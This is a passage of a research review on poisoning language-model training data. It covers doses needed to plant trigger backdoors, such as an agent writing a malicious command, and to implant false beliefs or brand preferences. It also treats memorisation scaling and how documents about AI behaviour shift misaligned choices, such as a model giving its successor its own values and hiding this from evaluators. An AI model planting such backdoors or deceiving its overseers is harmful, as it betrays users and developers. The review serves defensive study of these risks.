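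Other experiments do not show the same trend. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat their prompts, but saw no clear effect of size on the other three behaviours. Zhan and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller or the larger one. Graf and colleagues planted preferences instead of backdoors and found the opposite trend. The share of the effect that survived supervised fine-tuning fell from about 40% in a model with 65 million parameters to under 15% in one with 1.3 billion.

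### Smaller doses and the figure of 250

Hu and colleagues also tried lower doses of the stated-rule documents. For most of these runs, they sized the corpus to the model, using 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens for the three model sizes. The table shows the 32-try success rate with the rare string after all post-training. Each figure comes from a single model.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
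|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | not tested | not tested | 20.0% |

The 1.4% at 2,500 documents (0.0005% of the tokens) is 14 prompts out of 1,000, or about 22 of 32,000 individual tries. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real, but the estimate of its strength is very rough. A dose twenty times larger gave a lower rate, which the team attribute to chance differences between runs. The right comparison for the 1.4% is the 20.0% in the bottom row, which comes from a model with the same seed, not the three-model average of 10.5%.

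The 20.8% in the middle column is even harder to explain. The three models of that size with about 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0%, and none exceeded 9.4%. The model that scored 20.8% had a tenth as many poisoned documents, and their share of its training data was a quarter as large. Neither difference can explain its higher success rate, so the cause must be either chance or its shorter pretraining run.

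With the ordinary-text trigger, 250 documents also produced no successes at any of the three model sizes. The team tried 2,500 documents only in the two smaller models, and the finished agents still scored 0.0%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they tested nothing between 250 and about 500,000 documents, so the threshold for their most effective backdoor could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

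These failures do not contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents held nearly as many tokens as 2,500 of the agent documents. At that dose, gibberish appeared reliably in every model they trained, while the malicious command appeared on 0% to 1.4% of prompts, with 32 tries per prompt.

The two experiments differ in both the behaviour and the amount of later training, but the later training alone probably does not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning at 0.001% of a corpus of the same size, only twice the share that 2,500 agent documents represent. The main difficulty seems to be the behaviour itself, because an agent has to recognise the trigger among other instructions and write an exact command, whereas almost any disordered output counts as gibberish. The command is still a fixed string, and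 Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the user's machine or subtle flaws in the code that an agent writes. The doses for those remain unknown.

A very small share of training tokens can also plant a secret response that no training document contains. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) built texts that indirectly taught a model to follow one random sequence of tokens with another, so that a dataset's owner could detect its use. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, and 0.001% had some effect. The signal survived further training on a billion clean tokens in models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but that training used the same kind of text as pretraining and was not post-training into an assistant. The test was also lenient, since it counted a secret token if it was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. Data filtering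 could also remove the planted texts before training, because an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

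## How much text changes what a model claims or prefers?

A false claim or a slanted preference has no trigger, unlike a backdoor, so it has to change what the model writes whenever the subject comes up. It also competes with all the other training text on that subject.

### Planted brand preferences

Graf and colleagues took their design and three pairs of rival brands from Zhang and colleagues' planted-preference test. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one brand for reasons such as cost, comfort or reliability. They planted 40 in the pretraining data and kept 20 for the test. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the model always gives the higher probability to the sentence favouring the planted brand.

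The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. They then went through supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, averaged over the three pairs of rivals. The corpus sizes are calculated from the ratio of 40 tokens per parameter.

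| Model size | Training tokens | After pretraining, 0.001% dose | 0.01% dose | 0.1% dose | After fine-tuning, 0.001% dose | 0.01% dose | 0.1% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 10 billion | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
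| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the largest model, the last tenfold increase in dose, from about 5 million planted tokens to 52 million, raised the score by only 0.3 points. Higher scores were still possible, since no model scored above 74%. One possible reason for the small gain is that every dose consisted of the same 40 texts, so a larger dose repeated them more often without adding new arguments or wording.

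At the lowest dose, the effect grew with model size, but so did the amount of planted text, because the dose was a share of the corpus and larger models trained on larger corpora. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on somewhat under 300,000 planted tokens, and their scores rose by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. Similar token counts did not always have such similar effects, since about 600,000 planted tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest by 11.2.

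Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The largest kept 21% of its shift at the lowest dose and 14% at the highest, while the smallest kept 60% and 40%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining effect no longer rose steadily with the dose, and differences of about a point are probably noise with only 20 test questions per pair of rivals.

Several differences in design could explain why the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues instead fired more often in larger models:

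- **Skill.** Larger models are better at writing an exact command, as the agent had to. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences takes no comparable skill.
- **Competing data.** Fine-tuning on chat teaches a model new ways to answer ordinary questions, including questions about products, whereas the agent's trigger never appeared in its clean training. If larger models also learn more from the same fine-tuning examples, as Bowen and colleagues generally found, they would lose more of a planted preference.
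- **Variety.** The agent's poisoned documents came in 50 styles, while each brand preference rested on 40 texts.
- **Size range.** The two experiments overlap only between about 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so the trends could in principle both be right.

The test format also changed. The models answered in the format of the planted texts before fine-tuning and in a chat format afterwards. Graf and colleagues planted the texts as conversations between a user and an assistant, as questions and answers marked "Q" and "A", and as plain text with no labels. At the highest dose, all three raised the largest model's score by 18 to 19 points after pretraining. After fine-tuning, the labelled versions kept 2 to 3 points of that gain and the plain text kept none. In the smallest model, however, the plain text kept the most, so a mismatch in format cannot fully explain the drop.

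### Documents written to teach a fact

A developer can also plant a belief on purpose, through synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that all treat an invented fact as true. The model under study then trains on them as it would on ordinary text. Safety researchers are interested in the method because controlling a model's beliefs could help them test or restrain it.

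Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method on Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained. They implanted 24 false claims, normally one per model. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and found that the models' answers typically began to agree with the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

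That is roughly 2 to 12 times as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor. The conditions were much more favourable, though. Half of the documents supported the claim, and they came at the very end of training, with no later stage to weaken their effect. The same number of documents scattered through a pretraining corpus might do much less.

How many documents a claim needed depended on how plausible it was. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four groups:

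| Kind of claim | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and looked like genuine knowledge inside the model |
| False but conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, usually by 10,000 documents |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Took hold, usually by 10,000 documents |
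| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Needed more documents and often gave way under scrutiny |

The first group is a weak test because the unmodified model already tended to give the false answer to questions about those events. Across all 24 claims, belief after training tended to be stronger where the unmodified model had given the false option more probability in multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The unmodified model's ratings of the claims' plausibility predicted belief less well.

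The models usually kept their beliefs in the more plausible claims, both when told that they had just been trained on something false and when a second model argued against those claims for four turns. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text, so whether it seemed to believe the law depended on the question.

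Belief in the claim was about the same whether the documents attributed it to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the documents' effect on some tests, but it also made them more generic.

Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in six of the claims stayed level or grew stronger with size. Graf and colleagues likewise found no sign before fine-tuning that larger models resisted the planted preference. Their larger models showed resistance only after fine-tuning, a stage that the models with implanted facts did not go through.

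### False statements against true ones

Neither experiment controlled how much true text on the same subject the model saw alongside the false text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied this in *Layer of Truth*. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, only on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest. In each run, a fixed proportion of the statements gave a plausible wrong answer, such as a tiger instead of a cheetah.

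When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the planted false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, they gave it over 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The abstract also reports a rate above 55% for the 50% case, but the detailed results do not support this. Another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Excluding those, the models gave the false answer between a third and half of the time when true and false statements were evenly split.

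Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a similar balance by counting statements. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on short sentences about capital cities, with 465 true statements for each country. For eleven countries, they also included false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases, and with 1,000 they preferred it in every case. The models went through the data three times.

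In both experiments, a roughly even mix in the latest training led to a roughly even mix of answers, even though the original pretraining had presumably contained far more true statements than false ones. Recent, concentrated text seems to affect answers much more than old text. The false capitals made up 21% of all training tokens at the lower count and 35% at the higher, which are extreme shares by the standards of a web corpus. But 1,000 statements is not a general threshold, since Tian and Rizoiu found that with other training recipes, 128 false statements per fact were enough to make three larger models prefer the false capital in 98% to 100% of cases.

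Further training does little to reverse a learned false claim if the new text doesn't cover the same subject. In one test, Tian and Rizoiu further trained models that had learned the false capitals, using geography text that omitted the affected countries. The models preferred the true capital on only 14 of 165 questions. After the same amount of training on true statements about those countries, they preferred it on 163. The brand preferences, by contrast, faded under fine-tuning that was not meant to correct them, perhaps because a slight preference between two brands is easier to lose than an answer that training has made nearly certain.

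### Answers, decisions and benchmarks

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question may not act on it. To measure this, Tian and Rizoiu built a game with eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false one. The model never sees all eight cards at once. A simple program asks it seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities, then picks the card that best fits the answers.

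Eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, were trained on 1,000 false statements per country. On direct questions, they preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. The program also made other mistakes. With Gemma-2-9B, its overall accuracy fell 26 points, from 88% to 62%, while its choice of false capitals rose by 10 points.

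Conversely, a dose too small to change a model's answer can still change what someone does with its output. At 500 false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so direct questions would not have detected an effect on those facts. Yet the program switched from the true capital to the false one on 26 game boards about them. Chance differences between models trained on true statements would be expected to produce only about 3 such switches.

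The facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted carried over to practical tasks much better than the false capitals did. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when writing software for an oven. More varied training text may be part of the reason, since the false capitals came in five sentence templates. When Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but drew them from fewer distinct prompts, answers to direct questions barely changed, but the effect on indirect questions became much weaker. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times produced nearly as much belief. For one implausible claim, cutting the set to 2,000 documents and repeating them lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

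General benchmarks are poor at detecting these changes. Tian and Rizoiu tested a 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Training on false capitals lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points, but training on true capitals lowered it almost as much. The difference was 0.3 points, well within chance, so the drop reflected the narrow extra training rather than the falsehood. For a second set of models, trained on false or true material about the spleen, the difference was 0.2 points.

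### A real false story and its correction

Much less text may be enough when the model knows little about the subject. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 passages from such posts. The passages came to 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of a short training run.

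The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of these models' 36 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 from models trained on unrelated text. The count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across runs with different random seeds. Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the planted figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8, some of which gave 13 or 133.

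This is hundreds of times less text than the 1 to 5 million tokens that implanted facts needed, but the comparison is loose. The model was far smaller, and by their standards, Slocum and colleagues would not count a claim that appears in fewer than half of the answers as an established belief. The claim also had less earlier training to overcome, since the original model's training data probably contained few accounts of a single police statement.

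Another set of models, trained on corrected versions of the same posts, asserted arson arrests in only 3 of 36 answers, so the correction mostly kept the false story out. But 18 of their 36 answers gave a wrong number of people charged, often 14 instead of 24, compared with 17 for models trained on the false posts and 2 for models trained on unrelated text. The corrected posts had taught the models to mention the charges without teaching them the right figure.

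Accurate text on a subject can also make a model produce errors about it, which makes it harder to count the documents that carry a signal. A rebuttal that repeats a false claim to deny it could have a stronger effect, but Tian and Rizoiu left out the only rebuttal in their collection of posts.

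## Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

A larger corpus protects a model from planted text only if the text's effect depends on its share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean text made little difference to backdoors, but Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that it clearly affected what models memorise.

### The Hubble models

Hubble is a suite of open models with about 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, built to study memorisation. Wei and colleagues trained models of each size on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. The smaller corpus is part of the larger one. They trained two models for each combination of model size and corpus, one on the web text alone and one on the same text with extra passages inserted, for a total of eight.

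The inserted texts represented copyrighted prose, personal information and test answers. They included 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the texts that never appeared were a fair comparison for those that did. Some small collections used fewer levels. The team also searched the web text for existing copies and deleted 7,540 documents to keep the counts accurate. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

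For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every task when it trained on the larger corpus. The team conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison shows that dilution reduces memorisation, but not that share alone determines the effect. If it did, 80 copies in 500 billion tokens would have the same effect as 16 copies in 100 billion, and the experiment did not test 80 copies.

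How many copies a model needed varied with the task and the test. These results come from models trained on the smaller corpus:

- **Personal details.** After 16 copies of a biography, the larger model could fill in a missing detail almost every time if it saw the rest of the biography. It did much worse when it saw only the person's name.
- **Chat logs.** After 64 copies, the larger model could match a description of a person to the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The description itself had never been in the training data.
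- **Wikipedia passages.** Four copies measurably raised the probability that the larger model gave to a passage. It took 16 before the model could continue passages word for word more often than an unexposed model.
- **Benchmark questions.** A single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks, but accuracy on unseen questions from the same benchmarks barely improved. On a fourth benchmark, models that had seen questions in multiple-choice form did worse on a fill-in-the-blank version as the number of copies grew.

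The team also tested whether an outsider could tell inserted texts from texts the model had never seen, using only the model's prediction error. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the scores for the two models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion | Test questions, 1 billion | Test questions, 8 billion |
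|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On book passages and biographies, the larger model, which had eight times as many parameters, scored about as well with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64.

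### Early and late insertions

Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The number of copies and their share of the corpus were the same in all six, but how much the models memorised depended on when the texts appeared. The model trained on them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout.

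Checkpoints showed the same pattern during training. Memorisation rose while the texts were appearing, peaked once the last one had appeared, and then faded, even for texts with 256 copies. The team recommend that developers place sensitive text early and dilute it with more data. These differences can't be predicted from the number of documents or their share, because neither measures how much training follows the last exposure.

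### Why dilution might spare a backdoor

Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model and the corpus together, whereas the main Hubble comparison kept model size fixed. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. The Hubble scores partly support this idea. Under a strict share rule, a corpus eight times larger would require eight times as many copies, but a model eight times larger would need only about a quarter as many. The number of copies needed would therefore roughly double, a change that is easy to miss in a noisy experiment.

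However, model size can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also held model size fixed while varying the amount of clean text fourfold in pretraining and a hundredfold in fine-tuning, and the number of poisoned documents or examples needed hardly changed. The amount of training relative to model size doesn't distinguish the two studies either. The larger Hubble models trained on about 12 and 60 tokens per parameter, and the half- and double-data backdoor runs used about 10 and 40.

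Another possibility is that the backdoor dose was too large for dilution to show. The 250 poisoned documents are close in number to Hubble's highest level of 256 copies, at which both model sizes already had perfect scores on the larger corpus. They also contain far more text: 420,000 tokens, compared with roughly 25,000 in 256 copies of Hubble's inserted texts, which averaged about 100 tokens each. This could explain why the finished models looked alike, but not why the larger models also began to produce gibberish after similar numbers of documents, because a ceiling on scores would not hide a difference in when the behaviour began.

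Forgetting between exposures could explain the dilution in Hubble. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 parameter updates in the smaller corpus and once every 15,000 in the larger one. The early and late insertions show that models forget, but the experiment does not measure how much of the dilution comes from longer gaps. Souly and colleagues used one poisoned document for every billion tokens even in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, whereas the 16 copies of a Hubble text were 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 31 billion in the larger. Their documents may have been too close together for forgetting to matter.

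Clean text had a clearer effect in one of their fine-tuning tests, where all the poisoned examples came at the end. It took fewer poisoned examples to implant the backdoor after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. The team had no good explanation, but the result shows that the amount of clean data can matter even for a backdoor when the order changes.

A fourth explanation is that a rare trigger has no competing data. This fits the high threshold for the credential-stealing backdoor of Pallakonda and colleagues, whose clean data did compete with the poison. But the explanation is still a conjecture, and a lack of competing data is not enough to prevent dilution. Hubble shows dilution even for invented people's identification numbers, which have no rival versions in the corpus.

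The amount of information a model has to learn may also matter. To memorise a book passage, it has to store details that are useful only for that passage, whereas it can learn a single simple rule from 250 different poisoned documents. An experimenter could test this by planting both kinds of text in the same corpora and varying the amount of clean text.

### Facts that a model skips

Limited storage could explain more generally when frequency matters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. They varied the share of training tokens that came from the biographies and tested whether the model could complete sentences about each person.

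Accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up a large enough share of the training data, then rose. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, learned almost none of them at shares of 10% to 25% and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero at shares up to 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. The researchers call this sudden change a phase transition. They found a similar jump when they kept the share fixed and increased the model's size.

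Longer training did not remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended training to 512 billion tokens with biographies at 20% of the data. The smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both still had accuracy near zero. Many exposures can therefore have almost no effect if they make up too small a share of the training data.

In the same experiment, the number of exposures was a good guide to learning when the biographies' share was well above the threshold, but frequency became decisive near it. As the researchers reduced the share from 80% to 40%, the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the dilution, so each biography needed about the same number of appearances. Below 40%, training time grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than twice what even an exponential curve predicted.

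The frequency that matters is that of each fact, since devoting a large share of the training data to biographies did not help if each one was rare. Discarding some biographies could even increase the number the model learned. When the team kept 56.25% of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each appeared more often, accuracy across the full set rose from near zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still near zero.

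### The threshold law

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a problem of allocating limited capacity. Let $M$ be the amount of information a model can store. If the model spends all of it on web text, its average error on that text is

$$F(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the error that no model can remove and $\alpha$ describes how quickly larger models improve. This has the same form as the model-size term in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The benefit of one more unit of capacity is the slope of the curve:

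$$-F'(M) = A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The model could instead use that unit to store part of a fact. Each stored bit saves one bit of prediction error whenever the fact comes up, so its average benefit is $f$, the frequency of the fact in the training data. If the facts are a small part of the corpus, a model that uses its capacity as well as possible will learn one only when $f$ exceeds the benefit of learning more about web text. The threshold frequency is therefore

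$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

A large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less by using more capacity on them, and rarer facts become worth storing. The jump is sudden because all the biographies appear equally often, so they become worth learning at the same point.

The team tested the exponent by training models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies and recording the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. The models' error on web text gave an $\alpha$ of about 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. The observed exponent was 1.152.

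As an example, suppose that a 1-billion-parameter model needs a fact to appear 1,000 times in 100 billion tokens, and that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. A model eight times larger has a threshold frequency $8^{1.283}$, or about 14, times lower. With the observed exponent, it is $8^{1.152}$, or about 11, times lower. Multiplying the threshold frequency by the size of the corpus gives the number of appearances needed:

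| Parameters | Training tokens | Appearances needed, predicted exponent | Appearances needed, observed exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 500 billion | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 8 billion | 100 billion | 70 | 90 |
| 8 billion | 800 billion | 560 | 730 |

If model size is fixed, the number of documents needed to change the model's behaviour rises in proportion to the corpus, as expected if their share matters. If the model grows with the corpus, its growth slightly more than offsets this increase, so the number needed falls somewhat. An experimenter who scaled both at once could easily mistake this small decline for a constant number.

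The law does not explain why extra clean text made little difference in the backdoor runs with a fixed model size. A backdoor may have a very low threshold, because one simple rule improves the prediction of hundreds of gibberish tokens in every poisoned document. All the runs could then have been well above the threshold, where Gu and colleagues also found that the number of exposures needed was roughly constant, but neither team tested this explanation.

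The derivation assumes a model that has trained long enough to use its capacity optimally, and it leaves out forgetting. Evidence from real models is less direct. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with questions about facts from Wikipedia, using page views as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in training data. The popularity a fact needed for models to answer correctly generally fell as models grew, but at different rates in different families. Real collections also mix facts of varying difficulty and frequency, so average accuracy can rise gradually even if each fact has a sharp threshold. This may be one reason Hubble's scores rise more smoothly.

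### Gradual damage to general quality

Halder and colleagues measured an effect for which the poisoned share is the natural unit. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with chat-like sequences, in which a trigger preceded either gibberish or French. They then ignored the backdoor and measured the damage to the model's predictions on clean text:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

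Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number. Both constants changed during training. For random gibberish, both were higher in larger models at the end of the planned training.

A smooth model would have an exponent of 2. Imagine one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, whose best value for clean text is $\theta_0$. Near that value the clean error is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so it rises by about $\frac{1}{2}h(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If the poison pulls on the parameter with slope $g$, training settles at a new point:

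$$\theta - \theta_0 \approx -\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}, \qquad \text{increase in clean error} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2 g^2}{2h}$$

The parameter moves in proportion to the amount of poison, but the added error grows with the square of that movement because the loss is flat at its minimum. Doubling a small dose of poison should therefore quadruple the added error. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for models with many parameters.

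If the exponent is not a whole number, at least one of these assumptions fails. The team suggest that a language model has many directions in which the bowl is almost flat, and that training stops before the model has settled in them. Longer training lets the model learn more from clean text in those directions, but also gives the poison more time to move it. The balance between these two effects can produce a fractional exponent. Measurements on one small model supported the idea of many nearly flat directions, but the team describe the link to real training as a hypothesis.

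They also solved a simplified model, a form of linear regression in which each training example carries information about only one parameter. When data are plentiful, every parameter receives many clean and poisoned examples, and their effects average out. When data are scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate a parameter, and clean examples about other parameters do not help. In one version, the damage was proportional to the poisoned share when data were plentiful and to the square root of that share when data were scarce. Cutting the share to a hundredth would therefore reduce the damage a hundredfold with plentiful data but only tenfold with scarce data. The scarce case resembles a rare trigger, because the rest of the corpus contains no information about the trigger, though damage in the regression means overall error rather than a planted behaviour.

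A power law of this kind has no threshold. If $a$ were 1.5, a tenth of the poison would do about a thirtieth of the damage, and smaller doses would do steadily less. By contrast, a backdoor can go from undetectable to reliable over a small range of doses, as it did between 100 and 250 documents. Perplexity on clean text averages small errors over everything the model predicts, whereas a backdoor test measures only the model's behaviour after the trigger. The power law may also not hold at such small doses, since Halder and colleagues tested larger shares of poison than most backdoor experiments do and warn against extending it to arbitrarily small ones.

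### When to count documents and when to use a share

The number of documents predicts a change in behaviour better than their share does when they all teach one simple response to something the rest of the corpus hardly mentions, and when they appear often enough for the model to learn that response despite some forgetting between them. The number can also be a good approximation for ordinary facts if the model and the corpus grow together. In both cases, the documents need to be spread through training.

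The share is a better predictor than the number of documents when the model stays the same size and has to memorise particular passages or many separate facts. It is also better when other documents teach a different answer, as in the experiments on true and false capital cities, or when the outcome is the model's general quality. For a collection of facts, the share for each fact is the useful figure, and the share for the whole collection can be misleading.

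Whether the number or the share matters makes a large difference for commercial models. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, matching the share that 250 documents had in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus would take about 14,000 documents. If 250 were still enough, they would be 60 billion tokens apart on average, almost 60 times the widest spacing at which the backdoor has worked in these experiments. Hubble's texts were that far apart only in the larger corpus, at between 4 and 16 copies, where memorisation was far from complete. A simple backdoor may be easier to retain than a passage of prose, but its success at a spacing of 1 billion tokens does not show whether it would work at 60 billion.

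## How much text about AI conduct changes how a model behaves?

Descriptions of AI systems in ordinary training data may also shape a model's behaviour, though very few of them are instructions. Researchers measure this influence by varying how much of this text a corpus contains, or how the AI systems in it behave, and then counting the trained model's bad choices.

### Documents about good and bad AI behaviour

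Tice and colleagues pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. For each of two models, they added synthetic documents about AI behaviour equal to about 1% of each stage, or 5.5 billion tokens in total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test questions from published material on AI safety. In one question, the model being tested has to design its own successor. The aligned choice is to give the successor the developers' goals, and the misaligned choice is to give it the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The team generated matching documents for 2,671 questions drawn mostly from articles, but none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

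| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The 1% of the corpus was split across situations, so the model trained on only about 2 million tokens for each matched question (about 2,800 documents averaging roughly 740 tokens). That is within the range of 1 to 5 million tokens at which models adopted the false claims that Slocum and colleagues tested.

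Documents about misbehaving AI had a much weaker effect, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many such stories. Filtering helped less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues explain that many of the good examples show an AI considering and rejecting a harmful action, while the filtered corpus contains almost no AI systems in high-stakes situations.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. Given a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Post-training made the model trained on good examples slightly worse in some settings. The team attribute this to safety examples that dealt with toxic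 or dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary web text. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training. But the team trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so they can't say how much results would vary between runs.

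Timing mattered more than quantity. The team also tried adding only 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. When tested before post-training, documents added later had a larger effect, whether they raised or lowered misalignment. After post-training, the model that saw good examples only in the extra stage made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model that had seen eleven times as much synthetic text throughout training. Documents about misbehaving AI could also cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices when they were added late.

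Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55% when the examples were added throughout training, while the score for following instructions did not change.

### Tests further from the documents

The main weakness of this evidence is the test. Every question offered two written options, most had matching documents, and the midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the format. A model could learn which option usually follows a description of an AI without becoming any safer on long tasks.

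Tice and colleagues accept that the test is simplistic. They reply that models of this size can't handle long tasks with tools, and that they chose to use their compute to compare several kinds of training data instead of training a single, more capable model. They say their scores measure a tendency, not what a model would carry out. The textbook questions partly address the objection because they had no matching documents, but they use the same two-option format.

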